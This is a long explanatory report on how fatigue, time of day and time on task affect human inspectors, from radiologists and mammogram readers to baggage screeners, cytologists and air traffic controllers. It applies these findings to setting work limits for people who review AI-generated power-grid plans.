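Hospital records show what happens in real work, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues, 2020) examined 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from one hospital over four years. Thirty-two radiologists in their final stage of training had read the scans outside normal hours, and senior doctors then reviewed every scan. The researchers counted a disagreement as an error if it affected the patient's care.

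The error rate was 2.0% by day (44 of 2,195 scans) and 3.0% at night (240 of 7,895), or about one more error per 100 scans at night. Twenty-two of the 32 radiologists had a higher error rate at night. During night shifts, the rate rose from 2.5% in the first half to 3.7% in the second.

These radiologists were fairly well rested by hospital standards. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020), they had at least 11 hours off before each shift, worked no more than five such shifts in a row and then had 48 hours off. The work was also lighter at night. Errors increased anyway, which suggests that rest rules of this kind do not remove the effect of working at night.

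Fatigue is not the only possible explanation, since Patient Safety Solutions points out that radiologists may rush towards the end of a shift to finish their reports or prepare for the handover. Error rates also rose during day shifts, from 1.1% in the morning to 2.6% in the afternoon, though this difference was not statistically significant. The afternoon rate is almost the same as the rate for the first half of the night, so hours on shift may matter as well as the time of day.

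Other hospitals have found smaller differences, or none:

- Zhou and colleagues report serious disagreements in 0.15% of advanced scans read by day and 0.23% of those read overnight, and suggest keeping advanced scans for the daytime where possible. For simpler images, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* gives rates of 0.13% and 0.14%.
- Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection*, found no significant difference between shifts in 1,006 X-rays. A published *Correction* adds that the residents did make more errors at night.
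- *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* found more serious disagreements about ankle X-rays between midnight and 8 a.m., but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.
- *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) found that seniors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports from the night than from the day, though again the difference was not significant.

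The last of these hospitals limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Its radiologists also wrote about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 during the day. Either the rest or the lighter workload could explain why they did no worse at night, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Patel and colleagues' radiologists also had a lighter workload at night but still made more errors, so a lighter workload does not always compensate for working at night.

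The mix of cases and staff also changes at night. Patients scanned at 3 a.m. may be more seriously ill, which gives the reader more to miss. Many hospitals staff the night shift with residents or with doctors working outside their speciality. In *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?* (2025), second readers found misdiagnoses in 20.2% of 464 scans of children read by on-call staff. General radiologists made more of them than residents did. Researchers who compare day and night without accounting for who was on duty could easily mistake a lack of specialist knowledge for fatigue.

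All of these studies can count only the errors that a second reader catches, so a tumour that both readers miss is recorded as agreement. The second reading can also come too late. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an English hospital where residents' provisional reports guide treatment overnight, before a consultant issues the final version. Patient Safety Solutions notes that the patient and the emergency doctor may both have gone home by the time the second reading arrives. An approved AI plan might run within seconds, so a next-day check could reveal a missed error only after the plan had run.

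### Noticing that a step needs thought

Plan review depends most on finding faults in someone else's work. Reviewers need to notice their own slips mainly when they approve a plan, and to revise their judgments once it is running. The radiology studies are therefore the closest guide, although reading a plan is a different skill from reading an X-ray, because a reviewer can reread a sentence and the fault may not be visible in the text.

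*Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* reports that laboratory studies of logical reasoning and complex decisions have typically concluded that sleep deprivation has minimal effects on them. It also describes an exception, a gambling task in which sleep-deprived people are worse at learning from wins and losses which decks of cards are worth choosing. In WSU News' *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, Whitney and colleagues similarly argue that earlier research overlooked how much depends on adapting to changing circumstances.

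A reasoning test also gives people the problem to solve, while the grid reviewer has to notice that there is one. If asked directly whether power can flow through a locked-open breaker, the reviewer would probably answer correctly even at 4 a.m., but may not think to ask that about step nine, which looks routine.

The chance of catching a fault is roughly the chance of noticing that a step needs thought, multiplied by the chance of then reasoning correctly about it. Suppose a rested reviewer notices 90% of faulty steps and judges 90% of those correctly, and so catches 81% of the faults. If fatigue reduces noticing to 60% and leaves reasoning unchanged, the reviewer catches only 54%. These figures are invented, but they show how a tired reviewer can do well on reasoning tests and still miss many more faults. Noticing depends on sustained attention, the ability that sleep loss harmed most in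 the experiments described earlier.

An AI component that criticises the plan could help by pointing out the steps that need thought, which would make the reviewer's task more like a reasoning test. But it would not help with faults like the locked breaker, which can be detected only from the shift log and are the main reason to have a human reviewer.

The number of extra misses fatigue causes depends on how often plans are faulty. In Hanna and colleagues' study, radiologists missed about 9 more of every 100 fractures after a night shift. If one plan in 50 contained a dangerous step and fatigue affected reviewers as much as it did the radiologists, a tired reviewer would let through about one extra dangerous plan in every 560. A team that reviews 40 plans a night would miss about one extra dangerous plan every two weeks, but might not find out until the plan caused damage. Patel and colleagues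 needed four years of records to detect a difference of one error in 100, even though senior doctors checked every scan.

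## How long can a person keep checking before accuracy falls?

A reviewer who slept for eight hours and starts work at 9 a.m. has no sleep debt and is far from the circadian low, but might still catch fewer faulty plans at 10.30 than at 9.15. If so, longer rest between shifts would not help, and an employer would have to limit time on task or the number of plans. Researchers have studied this since the Second World War, but laboratory experiments and workplace records have given different answers.

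### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth built to study the problem. Air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two positions instead of one. After half an hour they missed more of the jumps. Mackworth recommended limiting shifts to 30 minutes for any task that needs constant vigilance.

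Psychologists call the decline in detection with time on task the vigilance decrement. For example, a grid operator might notice nine out of ten brief warning lights in the first half hour of a watch and seven out of ten in the second. The decline is largest when events come quickly, or when the person has to compare each one with something held in memory. Some researchers think continuous watching overloads people, while others think it gives them too little to do.

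People can miss more faults because they have become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, or because they now want stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of faulty items a person catches and F is the share of sound items the person wrongly rejects, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling faulty items from sound ones, and a higher c means the person is more reluctant to reject an item.

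Suppose a reviewer starts the morning by catching 80% of faulty plans and wrongly rejecting 10% of sound ones. An hour later, the reviewer catches 70% and wrongly rejects 5.5%. The reviewer's ability to tell faulty plans from sound ones (d′) is 2.12 both times, but their reluctance to reject a plan (c) has risen from 0.22 to 0.54. Among 1,000 plans of which 20 are faulty, wrong rejections fall from 98 to 54 and misses rise from 4 to 6. Total errors drop from 102 to 60, so an employer who tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement even though more faulty plans got through.

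### Accuracy after a day of reading

Radiologists find fewer fractures at the end of a normal working day. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues tested 40 radiologists and residents on 60 bone X-rays, half of them with fractures, once before any work and once after a day of reading. The readers' accuracy, measured by area under the curve as in the night-shift experiment described earlier, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. They also focused their eyes less accurately and felt more tired. In Diagnostic Imaging's report of the study, Krupinski called the difference small, at around 4%. The drop is about a quarter of the one Hanna and colleagues measured between the end of a day shift and the end of a night shift, though the readers and the X-rays were different.

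Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, found a similar loss of accuracy in detecting small lung growths on CT scans. Both experiments compare the start and end of a working day, so they are evidence about the duty period but do not show how long a single session should last.

In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six earlier experiments, including these two, to see how radiologists' decisions changed from the first case in a session to the last.

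| Images | Cases in a session | Change in share of abnormal cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41 percentage points |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8 points |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 point (not significant) |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 points (not significant) |
| Mammograms | 27 | +15 points |

Readers sped up during the session by between 9% and 23% wherever reading times were recorded. In the bone X-rays, they detected nearly the same share of fractures throughout, but their accuracy in clearing healthy bones rose by 27 points. This would happen if readers began to require stronger evidence before reporting a fracture and most of the fractures were obvious enough to meet that higher threshold.

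The CT result is alarming, but the experiment was unusual. The scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down or go back when they were unsure. Krupinski and colleagues suggest that letting readers control the display might reduce the effects of fatigue. Most of the experiments also used only a few case orders, so harder cases late in the session may explain part of the change. The readers also knew they were taking a test and that no patient would suffer from a mistake.

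### A million mammograms

A much larger test, with real patients, comes from English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms in batches of about 35 women. If both read a batch in the same order and become less vigilant as they go, both will be least vigilant for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that if one of them read the batch backwards, a fresh reader could catch what a tired one missed. They randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

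Changing the order made almost no difference. The two readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, but the 95% confidence interval rules out a gain that large. The readers also didn't disagree more often when they worked in opposite orders, though they should have if each was alert for different women.

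Individual readers were also about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first. Short sessions only partly explain this, because a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes and the vigilance decrement in laboratories is usually complete after 25 to 35. However, the researchers did not record how long the readers had already worked that day, how many breaks they took or how tired they felt.

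Many readers go straight from one batch to the next. In the 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same trial's records to follow them for up to 200 women after a break of at least 20 minutes. They also counted cancers that came to light within three years of a clear result, which show what the readers had missed. Neither the detection rate nor the share of cancers found changed significantly. False alarms fell steadily, and so did the share of women whom readers wanted to call back for more tests:

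| Position since last break | Women called back | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the top and bottom rows is 28,400 women called back. The pattern was the same whichever end of the batch readers started from, so the order of the patients did not cause it. The researchers conclude that breast screening services should let experts choose how long their sessions last.

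The evidence for stable detection is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because cancers are rare. For every five extra women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise, so a modest decline is possible. Readers also decided when to stop, so they could take a break when their concentration was failing, which would leave few readings made in that state.

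Detection did fall slightly in Norway. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report a study of mammograms from 610,104 women there, in which detection fell by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, or 5%, over the first 100 cases. False alarms fell by 10 per 1,000, so readers missed one more cancer for every 50 false alarms they avoided. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries raised their threshold for calling women back as they went on. English readers call back women with very slight signs of cancer, so they can become much stricter before they start missing real cases. This explanation fits the data, but the two countries also differ in their patients and in how often they screen them.

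After a break, readers seem to flag cases more readily again. *The time course of cancer detection performance*, by Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, reports that seven readers called back 2.3 percentage points more women among the first ten cases after a break than among the next ten. In breast screening this is mostly a drawback, because it worries healthy women. It might be useful in plan review, where wrongly rejecting a plan usually wastes time but missing a fault could cause a blackout.

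### The fall from 78% to 66%

A much steeper decline appears in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which presents FALCON, a method for deciding which cases an AI system should pass to a human expert who is getting tired. The paper checks its model of fatigue against real people using a curve in which radiologists' recall falls from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms in a row. "Recall" here means the share of abnormal cases that a person finds, not calling a patient back, as it does in screening.

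*Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997) used results from a British scheme in which radiologists test themselves on a set of difficult mammograms. Its abstract reports that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes and did not vary significantly with the time of day, but it gives no percentages. A 2014 review by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describes the set as 120 cases, about a third of them malignant, and the result as a trend towards more misses and fewer false alarms.

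The fall in false alarms matters because Zhang and colleagues treat the curve as a general loss of accuracy. In a set where a third of the cases are malignant, a 12-point fall in detection and a 6-point fall in false alarms cancel out, so overall accuracy stays the same. The radiologists may have become stricter about what they call cancer without becoming worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

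The original study therefore supports only the narrower claim that some readers of a hard test set found fewer cancers after a little over an hour. The later study of a million women did not find a comparable drop in real screening. An employer should not use the fall from 78% to 66% to decide how many plans a person can review.

### Airport X-rays and the 20-minute norm

Under a 2015 EU aviation security regulation, people who screen cabin baggage should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

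*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) describes the 20-minute limit on continuous baggage screening as a precaution without clear empirical support. In the study, professional screeners checked simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not fall over the hour in either group. The breaks did reduce distress, which is a reason to keep them even if they do not prevent misses.

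In a simulation, as in a radiology test set, missing something harms nobody, so people may not behave as they would at work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss experiments in working airports, which partly address this weakness. Screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many simulated threats as those who kept to 20 minutes. They also felt more engaged when they could choose when to stop. Among 22 screeners at an international airport, detection declined over time when bags came through quickly, but not at low or medium workloads.

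The evidence gives little reason to prefer a 20-minute limit to one of 40 or 60 minutes at a quiet checkpoint, but some reason to keep a limit at a busy one. The exception for interrupted flows fits this pattern fairly well. But even a perfect break rule would only preserve screeners' starting accuracy, which may be low. Screeners in an undercover US test missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

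### The limit of 100 slides a day

The best-known volume cap applies to US laboratory staff who look for abnormal cells under a microscope, mostly in cervical smears. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid these workers by the slide and let them read so many that they missed cancers. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which required a limit on the number of slides a person may screen in 24 hours.

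The resulting regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, sets the limit at 100 slides and requires the worker to spread them over at least eight hours. This allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Anyone who spends less than eight hours on slides has a lower limit:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

A person who reads slides for four hours and does other work for the rest of the day may examine up to 50. The formula stops workers from using up the whole daily cap in the first two hours. It still lets them rush through ten easy slides to spend longer on a hard one, which is probably good.

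The regulation counts slides across all the laboratories where a person works, so taking a second job does not raise the limit. Laboratories must not treat the 100-slide maximum as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each worker, based partly on a recheck of at least 10% of the cases the worker passed as normal, and review it every six months.

There is a strong case for capping daily slides, because payment by the slide rewards people for looking less carefully. The case for setting the cap at 100 slides a day is much weaker, since the regulation does not base that number on any experiment comparing misses at, say, 80, 100 and 120. Personal limits are easier to defend because they depend on how many abnormal slides each worker misses. English guidance for the same job instead limits time on task, with a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

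Evidence from other inspection work does not settle the right number of reviews per day either. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. A single incident cannot show how the risk grows with volume, or whether the radiologist would have made the same mistake on a day with fewer cases.

Checking very few cases may also reduce accuracy. British mammogram readers have a minimum of 5,000 women a year but no maximum. In *How much is enough?*, Scott and Gale compared the working habits of 451 of these readers with their scores on a set of 60 difficult cases. Those who read more than 400 cases a week found more cancers than those who read fewer than 100. But weekly volume no longer predicted scores after the researchers adjusted for years of experience and usual session length, so the busiest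 readers may have done better because they were more experienced. Practice builds over a year and fatigue within a day, so a plan reviewer could need both a yearly minimum and a daily maximum.

The same survey suggests that people ignore limits they find unrealistic. Earlier researchers had recommended reading mammograms for no more than 30 minutes at a time. Only nine of the 451 readers usually stopped within 30 minutes, and the most common session length was 60 to 89 minutes. Those nine scored worse than the others, but they are too few to show that short sessions do harm.

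### Which tasks show a decline

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the tasks. On Mackworth's clock, a jump lasted only a moment, and an observer who missed it could not go back to look for it. Radar is somewhat similar, which is one argument for the two-hour limit on many air traffic controllers. A mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. This difference does not explain every result, since 16 radar operators in another field study showed no decline when researchers mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic.

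Control over pace also seems to matter. The largest fall in the radiology experiments came when the scans scrolled at a fixed speed, and the decline at the airport appeared only when bags came through quickly. By contrast, Spencer and Schurman found no change in detection during four hours of self-paced inspection for flaws in metal.

Reviewing a short queue of written plans resembles reading mammograms, because the reviewer can normally reread each plan. If 15 plans are waiting and each has a deadline, the work is more like busy baggage screening. Watching an approved plan as it runs is more like Mackworth's clock test, because a wrong reading may appear for only a few seconds. An employer might reasonably set a short limit for watching and a longer one for reading, even when the same person does both.

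Rare targets cause a different problem, which researchers call the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything come to expect nothing, search for less time and want stronger evidence before they report a fault. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' 2014 review describes an experiment in which untrained people searched images of baggage. Their miss rate rose during the session when 2% of bags contained a target, but not when targets were common. Short periods with many targets reversed the effect. One study of chest X-rays found no prevalence effect, so the effect may be weaker in experts. If good AI systems rarely propose a dangerous plan, reviewers will work under the conditions that produce the effect, and planted faults may help them more than extra breaks.

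Variety and a sense of purpose make a decline in accuracy less likely. Radiologists have both, because their images vary and they know that a missed cancer may kill someone. Many inspectors also have other duties that interrupt the checking. A review of inspection studies by Craig noted that they often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a stretch, even when the whole task lasts for hours. A reviewer who checks nearly the same fourteen-step AI plan every night lacks these advantages unless the employer provides them.

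Finally, people who showed no decline could often decide when to rest, which works only if they can tell that they need to. The mammogram readers in these studies worked mostly in the morning and afternoon, when people who have slept can probably judge this reasonably well. The experiments described earlier found that sleep loss harms that judgment. Employers would therefore be wise to schedule breaks for a reviewer working at 4 a.m., though a rested reviewer at 10 a.m. may safely choose their own.

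## What do the rules for air traffic controllers require?

Air traffic controllers can't slow down or stop when they're tired, as mammogram readers can, because the aircraft keep coming. They watch a group of aircraft continuously and intervene when two might get too close. Their rules therefore limit time on task as well as hours on duty. Britain and the United States have similar caps on both but require very different amounts of rest between shifts.

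### The UK limits

The British limits are in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. They are "acceptable means of compliance", which means an employer can keep to them to meet the legal requirement for a roster that manages fatigue.

A duty period may last up to 10 hours. The limit is 8 hours for an early start (between 5.30 and 6.29 a.m.) and 8.5 hours for a start between 6.30 and 7.59 a.m. A night duty, which is any duty that includes time between 1.30 and 5.29 a.m., may last up to 9.5 hours and must end by 7.30 a.m.

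Within a shift, a controller may handle traffic for no more than 2 hours without a break, and must have at least 30 minutes off for every 2 hours. Where traffic is light and intermittent, the limit rises to 4 hours and the break lengthens in proportion, to 45 minutes after 3 hours and 60 minutes after 4. Unit managers need an inspector's approval to treat their traffic as light.

Stints are shorter when a duty starts early. If the duty begins before 6 a.m., every stint is limited to 1.5 hours. If it begins between 6 and 6.29 a.m., only the first stint has that limit. A controller who starts at 5.45 a.m. can work until 1.45 p.m., in stints of no more than 1.5 hours.

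The rules include no similar reduction for night duties. Traffic is usually lightest at night, so a unit could qualify for the 4-hour limit during the circadian low.

Controllers must have 12 hours off between duties. They can agree to give up one of those hours, but only once in 30 days. After six duties in a row, or 50 hours of duty within six days, they get 60 hours off. They may work no more than two night duties in a row, and then need 54 hours off.

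The on-call rule is the most interesting one for a plan reviewer with a laptop beside the bed. An on-call period lasts up to 20 hours, and time at the workplace counts double:

hours waiting + 2 × hours at work ≤ 20

An on-call controller who comes in immediately can work for 10 hours, the same as the ordinary duty cap. One who comes in after waiting 10 hours can work for 5, and one who comes in after 16 can work for only 2. A controller who spends a night on call without being called in should not start another duty before midday. The UK Civil Aviation Authority doubles only the time spent at the place of work, so an employer who copied the rule unchanged would not double the time a reviewer spent approving plans from home.

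### The US limits

American limits come from a federal regulation, FAA orders, a national union contract and agreements at individual facilities. The FAA employs most controllers and also regulates them. Its scientific panel on controller fatigue described most of the limits below as they stood in early 2024, but the rest periods have changed since.

| Limit | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Longest duty | 10 hours, less for early, morning and night duties | 10 hours of handling traffic, with no cap on shifts spent on other work |
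| Longest stint without a break | 2 hours, or 4 in light traffic | 2 hours |
| Shortest break | 30 minutes for every 2 hours | No minimum length for rest breaks in 2024 |
| Rest between shifts | 12 hours | 10 hours since 2025 |
| Rest before a night shift | 12 hours | 12 hours in 2025, 10 hours in 2026 |
| Rest after a night shift | 54 hours | 12 hours since 2025 |

The federal rule limits a controller to 10 hours of work in any 24, unless the controller has a rest of at least 8 hours at or before the end of the first 10. Two 8-hour shifts with 8 hours between them therefore comply, although the controller works 16 hours out of 24.

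The lack of a minimum break matters most at night. According to the FAA panel, an area may have only two controllers overnight, often without a manager. They arrange long breaks to make up for the sleep they missed. If one calls in sick, the other may have nobody to take over and get little or no break. FAA orders also forbid sleep during any period when a controller has assigned duties, and the panel thought this wording might discourage controllers from sleeping on their breaks. In 2010, a working group recommended 2.5-hour breaks on overnight shifts.

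### The 2-2-1 rotation

The best-known American roster is the 2-2-1, which controllers also call the "rattler". It consists of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift, the American term for a shift with most of its hours between 10.30 p.m. and 6.30 a.m. Orasanu, Parke and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Schedule Changes for Air Traffic Service (ATS) Providers*, give typical hours. If the week begins on a Monday, they are:

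| Shift | Hours | Time off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | Monday, 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 15 hours |
| Afternoon | Tuesday, 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 9 hours |
| Morning | Wednesday, 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 15 hours |
| Morning | Thursday, 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 8 hours |
| Midnight | Thursday, 10 p.m. to Friday, 6 a.m. | 81 hours |

Each shift starts earlier in the day than the one before, so 40 hours of work fit into less than four days. This gives the controller a long weekend, and everyone shares the night work.

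The problem comes on Thursday, when the controller goes home at 2 p.m. and has to be back at 10 p.m. Travel and a meal might take three of those eight hours. The other five fall in the late afternoon and evening, when the body clock's drive for wakefulness is rising towards its peak. In NASA's field study, controllers woke at 4.20 a.m. on average before shifts that began between 5.30 and 8 a.m. A controller who woke at that time on Thursday and could not sleep between shifts would have been awake for almost 26 hours by the end of the midnight shift.

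The 2024 panel said that earlier studies that seemed to support the 2-2-1 had compared it only with other tiring schedules, such as quick clockwise rotations or five midnight shifts in a row. In one FAA laboratory experiment, people on a clockwise version, in which shifts start later as the week goes on, slept no more and were no more alert than people on the usual version. This suggests that reversing the order of the shifts isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the 2-2-1 is safe.

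The roster's popularity is also doubtful. In a survey of more than 4,000 controllers in 1999 and 2000, 86.5% named fatigue or sleep problems as a disadvantage of their shift system. Controllers most often said they would prefer to stay on the same shift for weeks or months. The survey is about 25 years old, and the panel recommended a new one.

### NASA's field study

Orasanu and colleagues, a team led from NASA's Ames Research Center, ran an online survey and a field study for the FAA. In the field study, 211 controllers at 30 facilities wore wrist monitors for 14 days, kept sleep logs, and took a five-minute version of the PVT three times per shift.

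The controllers slept for an average of 5.8 hours a night over the working week. They slept for 6.9 hours before an afternoon shift, 5.4 before an early morning shift and 3.25 before a midnight shift. Earlier FAA studies found averages of 2.4 and 3.5 hours before midnight shifts, so the result does not depend on one sample or method.

Reactions were slowest and lapses most frequent on midnight shifts. Reactions were also slower on early morning shifts, but lapses were no more common than on later ones. Performance declined during shifts, and also over the working week as sleep got shorter.

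The study also tested how much an extra hour off helps. Before early morning shifts, controllers with 9 hours off slept no longer than those with 8. Those with 10 hours or more slept significantly longer, but only on the fourth day of the week, not the third. This is reasonable evidence for a 10-hour minimum before a morning shift, but it is little help in setting the minimum before a midnight shift, when the time off falls in the afternoon and evening.

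Controllers had fewer lapses when they rated their workload higher, at all times of day. This result is evidence against the British rule that allows longer stints in light traffic, although the study measured workload only through the controllers' own ratings.

The survey drew 3,268 responses. Sixty-one per cent of respondents had caught themselves about to doze off on duty in the past year, and 18% reported an operational event, such as letting aircraft get too close. Of those who reported an event, 56% thought fatigue had contributed. In the small group who regularly worked six-day weeks, 32% reported an event, compared with 17% of everyone else. Only about 19% of fully qualified controllers answered, though, and tired controllers may have been more willing to. The field study used a reaction test instead of relying on controllers' own accounts of their fatigue, but the test cannot show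 how many conflicts between aircraft a controller would miss.

### The 2024 expert panel

In December 2023, after press reports of exhausted controllers and a series of close calls, the head of the FAA gave three sleep scientists, Mark Rosekind, Erin Flynn-Evans and Charles Czeisler, ten weeks to review controllers' schedules. They visited four facilities and analysed 747,177 records of working hours and days off, covering 10,363 controllers over the first ten weeks of 2024.

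Some shifts had begun with too little time off:

| Intended minimum | Shifts that fell short in ten weeks |
|---|---|
| 8 hours off before any shift | 442, including 192 with less than 4 hours off |
| 9 hours off before a morning shift | 562, or about 1% of morning shifts |
| 8 hours off before a same-day midnight shift | 148, or about 0.4% of these shifts |

One controller apparently had only 50 minutes between two eight-hour shifts. Another had about four hours off between a 15.2-hour shift and a 6.25-hour shift. Four controllers worked at least 30 days in a row in January, and one of them worked every day for ten weeks, almost always at night. The FAA panel considered these long runs allowable under existing policy, but in a later review of schedules the FAA counted more than six consecutive workdays as a violation, so the rules were apparently unclear even to the people studying them.

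The panel called its analysis exploratory. It could not tell from the records why a shift had started early, and some of the short gaps may have involved training or office work, which the limits did not fully cover. The panel knew of no accident or error connected with the short gaps.

The lawful schedules were a bigger problem than the violations. In January, 69% of midnight shifts began on the same day the controller finished a day shift, as in the 2-2-1. Over the ten weeks, more than 99% of such shifts came after the required eight hours off. NASA's results suggest that a controller with that much time off typically sleeps about three hours, so perfect compliance would have changed very little.

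The panel listed 58 possible improvements and urged the FAA to act quickly on four:

- combine the fixed limits and the fatigue risk management system into a single system
- find out why schedules were breaking the limits, then monitor and stop this without punishing anyone for the past
- replace the 2-2-1 with a schedule that takes sleep and the body clock into account
- require enough time off before every shift, for example 10 to 12 hours, and possibly more before midnight shifts

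The FAA ran its fatigue risk management system for controllers with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, and the panel found little evidence that anyone had checked whether the system worked.

### The new rest rules and the 2026 suspension

The FAA acted on the rest periods at once. *Updated Fatigue Rules* (Whitaker, 2024), a directive from the head of the agency dated 19 April, required at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift, to take effect within 90 days.

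The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, objected that the FAA had not consulted it. According to AVweb's *FAA Announces Revised Air Traffic Controller Rest Guidelines*, the union warned that immediate change would leave gaps in schedules, and that filling them with compulsory overtime would make controllers more tired, defeating the rule's purpose. In a May memo to staff, the FAA (2024) put the change on hold while the two sides discussed the science and how to apply it.

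The FAA and NATCA reached an agreement in July 2024. It requires 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, starting with the 2025 basic watch schedules, the yearly rosters that each facility negotiates (NATCA, 2024). The two sides also set up a group to find alternatives to the 2-2-1 schedule and end its use. The three panel members welcomed the deal in the FAA's announcement.

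Requiring 12 hours off before a midnight shift made the ordinary 2-2-1 schedule almost impossible. If the midnight shift starts at 10 p.m., the previous shift has to end by 10 a.m., so a full eight-hour shift would have to start by 2 a.m. For 2025 only, facilities could offer a six-hour shift before the midnight shift, with the other two hours worked earlier in the week, according to a summary by NATCA (2024). A controller could then work from 6 a.m. to noon and return at midnight.

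This arithmetic also supports NATCA's (2016) objection to an earlier proposal for nine hours off before midnight shifts. A longer gap before the midnight shift pushes that day's morning shift earlier, which cuts into sleep the night before. The objection is sound if the controller must work both shifts on the same day. It is much weaker if the controller has the whole day off before the midnight shift, but then someone else has to cover the morning.

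In July 2025, the FAA and the union suspended for 2026 the requirement that controllers have 12 hours off before a midnight shift. In NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update*, the union's president, Nick Daniels, explained that the rule had strained schedules at short-staffed facilities and that hiring and training would take time. The agreement text in that memo and the FAA's official notice, *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025), both keep the 12 hours off after a midnight shift, though Daniels's summary mistakenly describes those as the hours being paused.

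Controllers still get 10 hours off before a midnight shift, because that minimum applies to all shifts. According to Vasile, officials argued that the change would make staffing easier without undermining efforts to keep controllers rested. But with a 10-hour gap, the 2-2-1 schedule can return with only small changes. A controller can finish a normal morning shift at 2 p.m. and start the midnight shift at midnight. The two extra hours are in the late evening, when many people find it hard to fall asleep, though someone who has been up since before dawn would find it easier then than in the afternoon.

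### Staff shortages and overtime

The union's argument depends on understaffing being the main cause of overtime. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) tested this with FAA records from 2010 to 2024. Over that period, the number of controllers fell by 13% while traffic rose by 4%. Overtime per controller roughly quadrupled, from 2% of all hours worked to 9%. The FAA treats overtime above 2% at a facility as a possible sign of understaffing.

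In 2024, 31% of facilities were more than 10% below the FAA's staffing standard, but this shortage explains only part of the overtime. Facilities more than 15% below the standard used overtime for 9 to 12% of their hours, while those more than 15% above it still used 6 to 7%. The overall correlation between staffing and overtime was about −0.4, so staffing accounted for at most roughly a sixth of the variation in overtime between facilities.

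At 71 facilities, traffic fell and staffing improved between 2019 and 2024, yet overtime per controller rose by an average of 82%. One of them, the control tower at Columbus, Ohio, scheduled 27 controllers on a Monday when the FAA's scheduling software suggested 18. Some controllers there complained of compulsory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on the overtime days. Overtime rose most, by 138%, at facilities where traffic had grown and staffing had fallen, so the union's explanation fits those facilities better.

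Poor scheduling may account for much of the rest, but the National Academies did not have the shift records to prove it. The FAA bought a scheduling tool in 2010 but dropped plans to install it at every facility after the union reported bugs and conflicts with its contract. Most facilities use software that does little to stop a manager from breaking the fatigue rules. The FAA found more than 4,000 violations in published schedules for 2024, before any changes for bad weather or sick leave.

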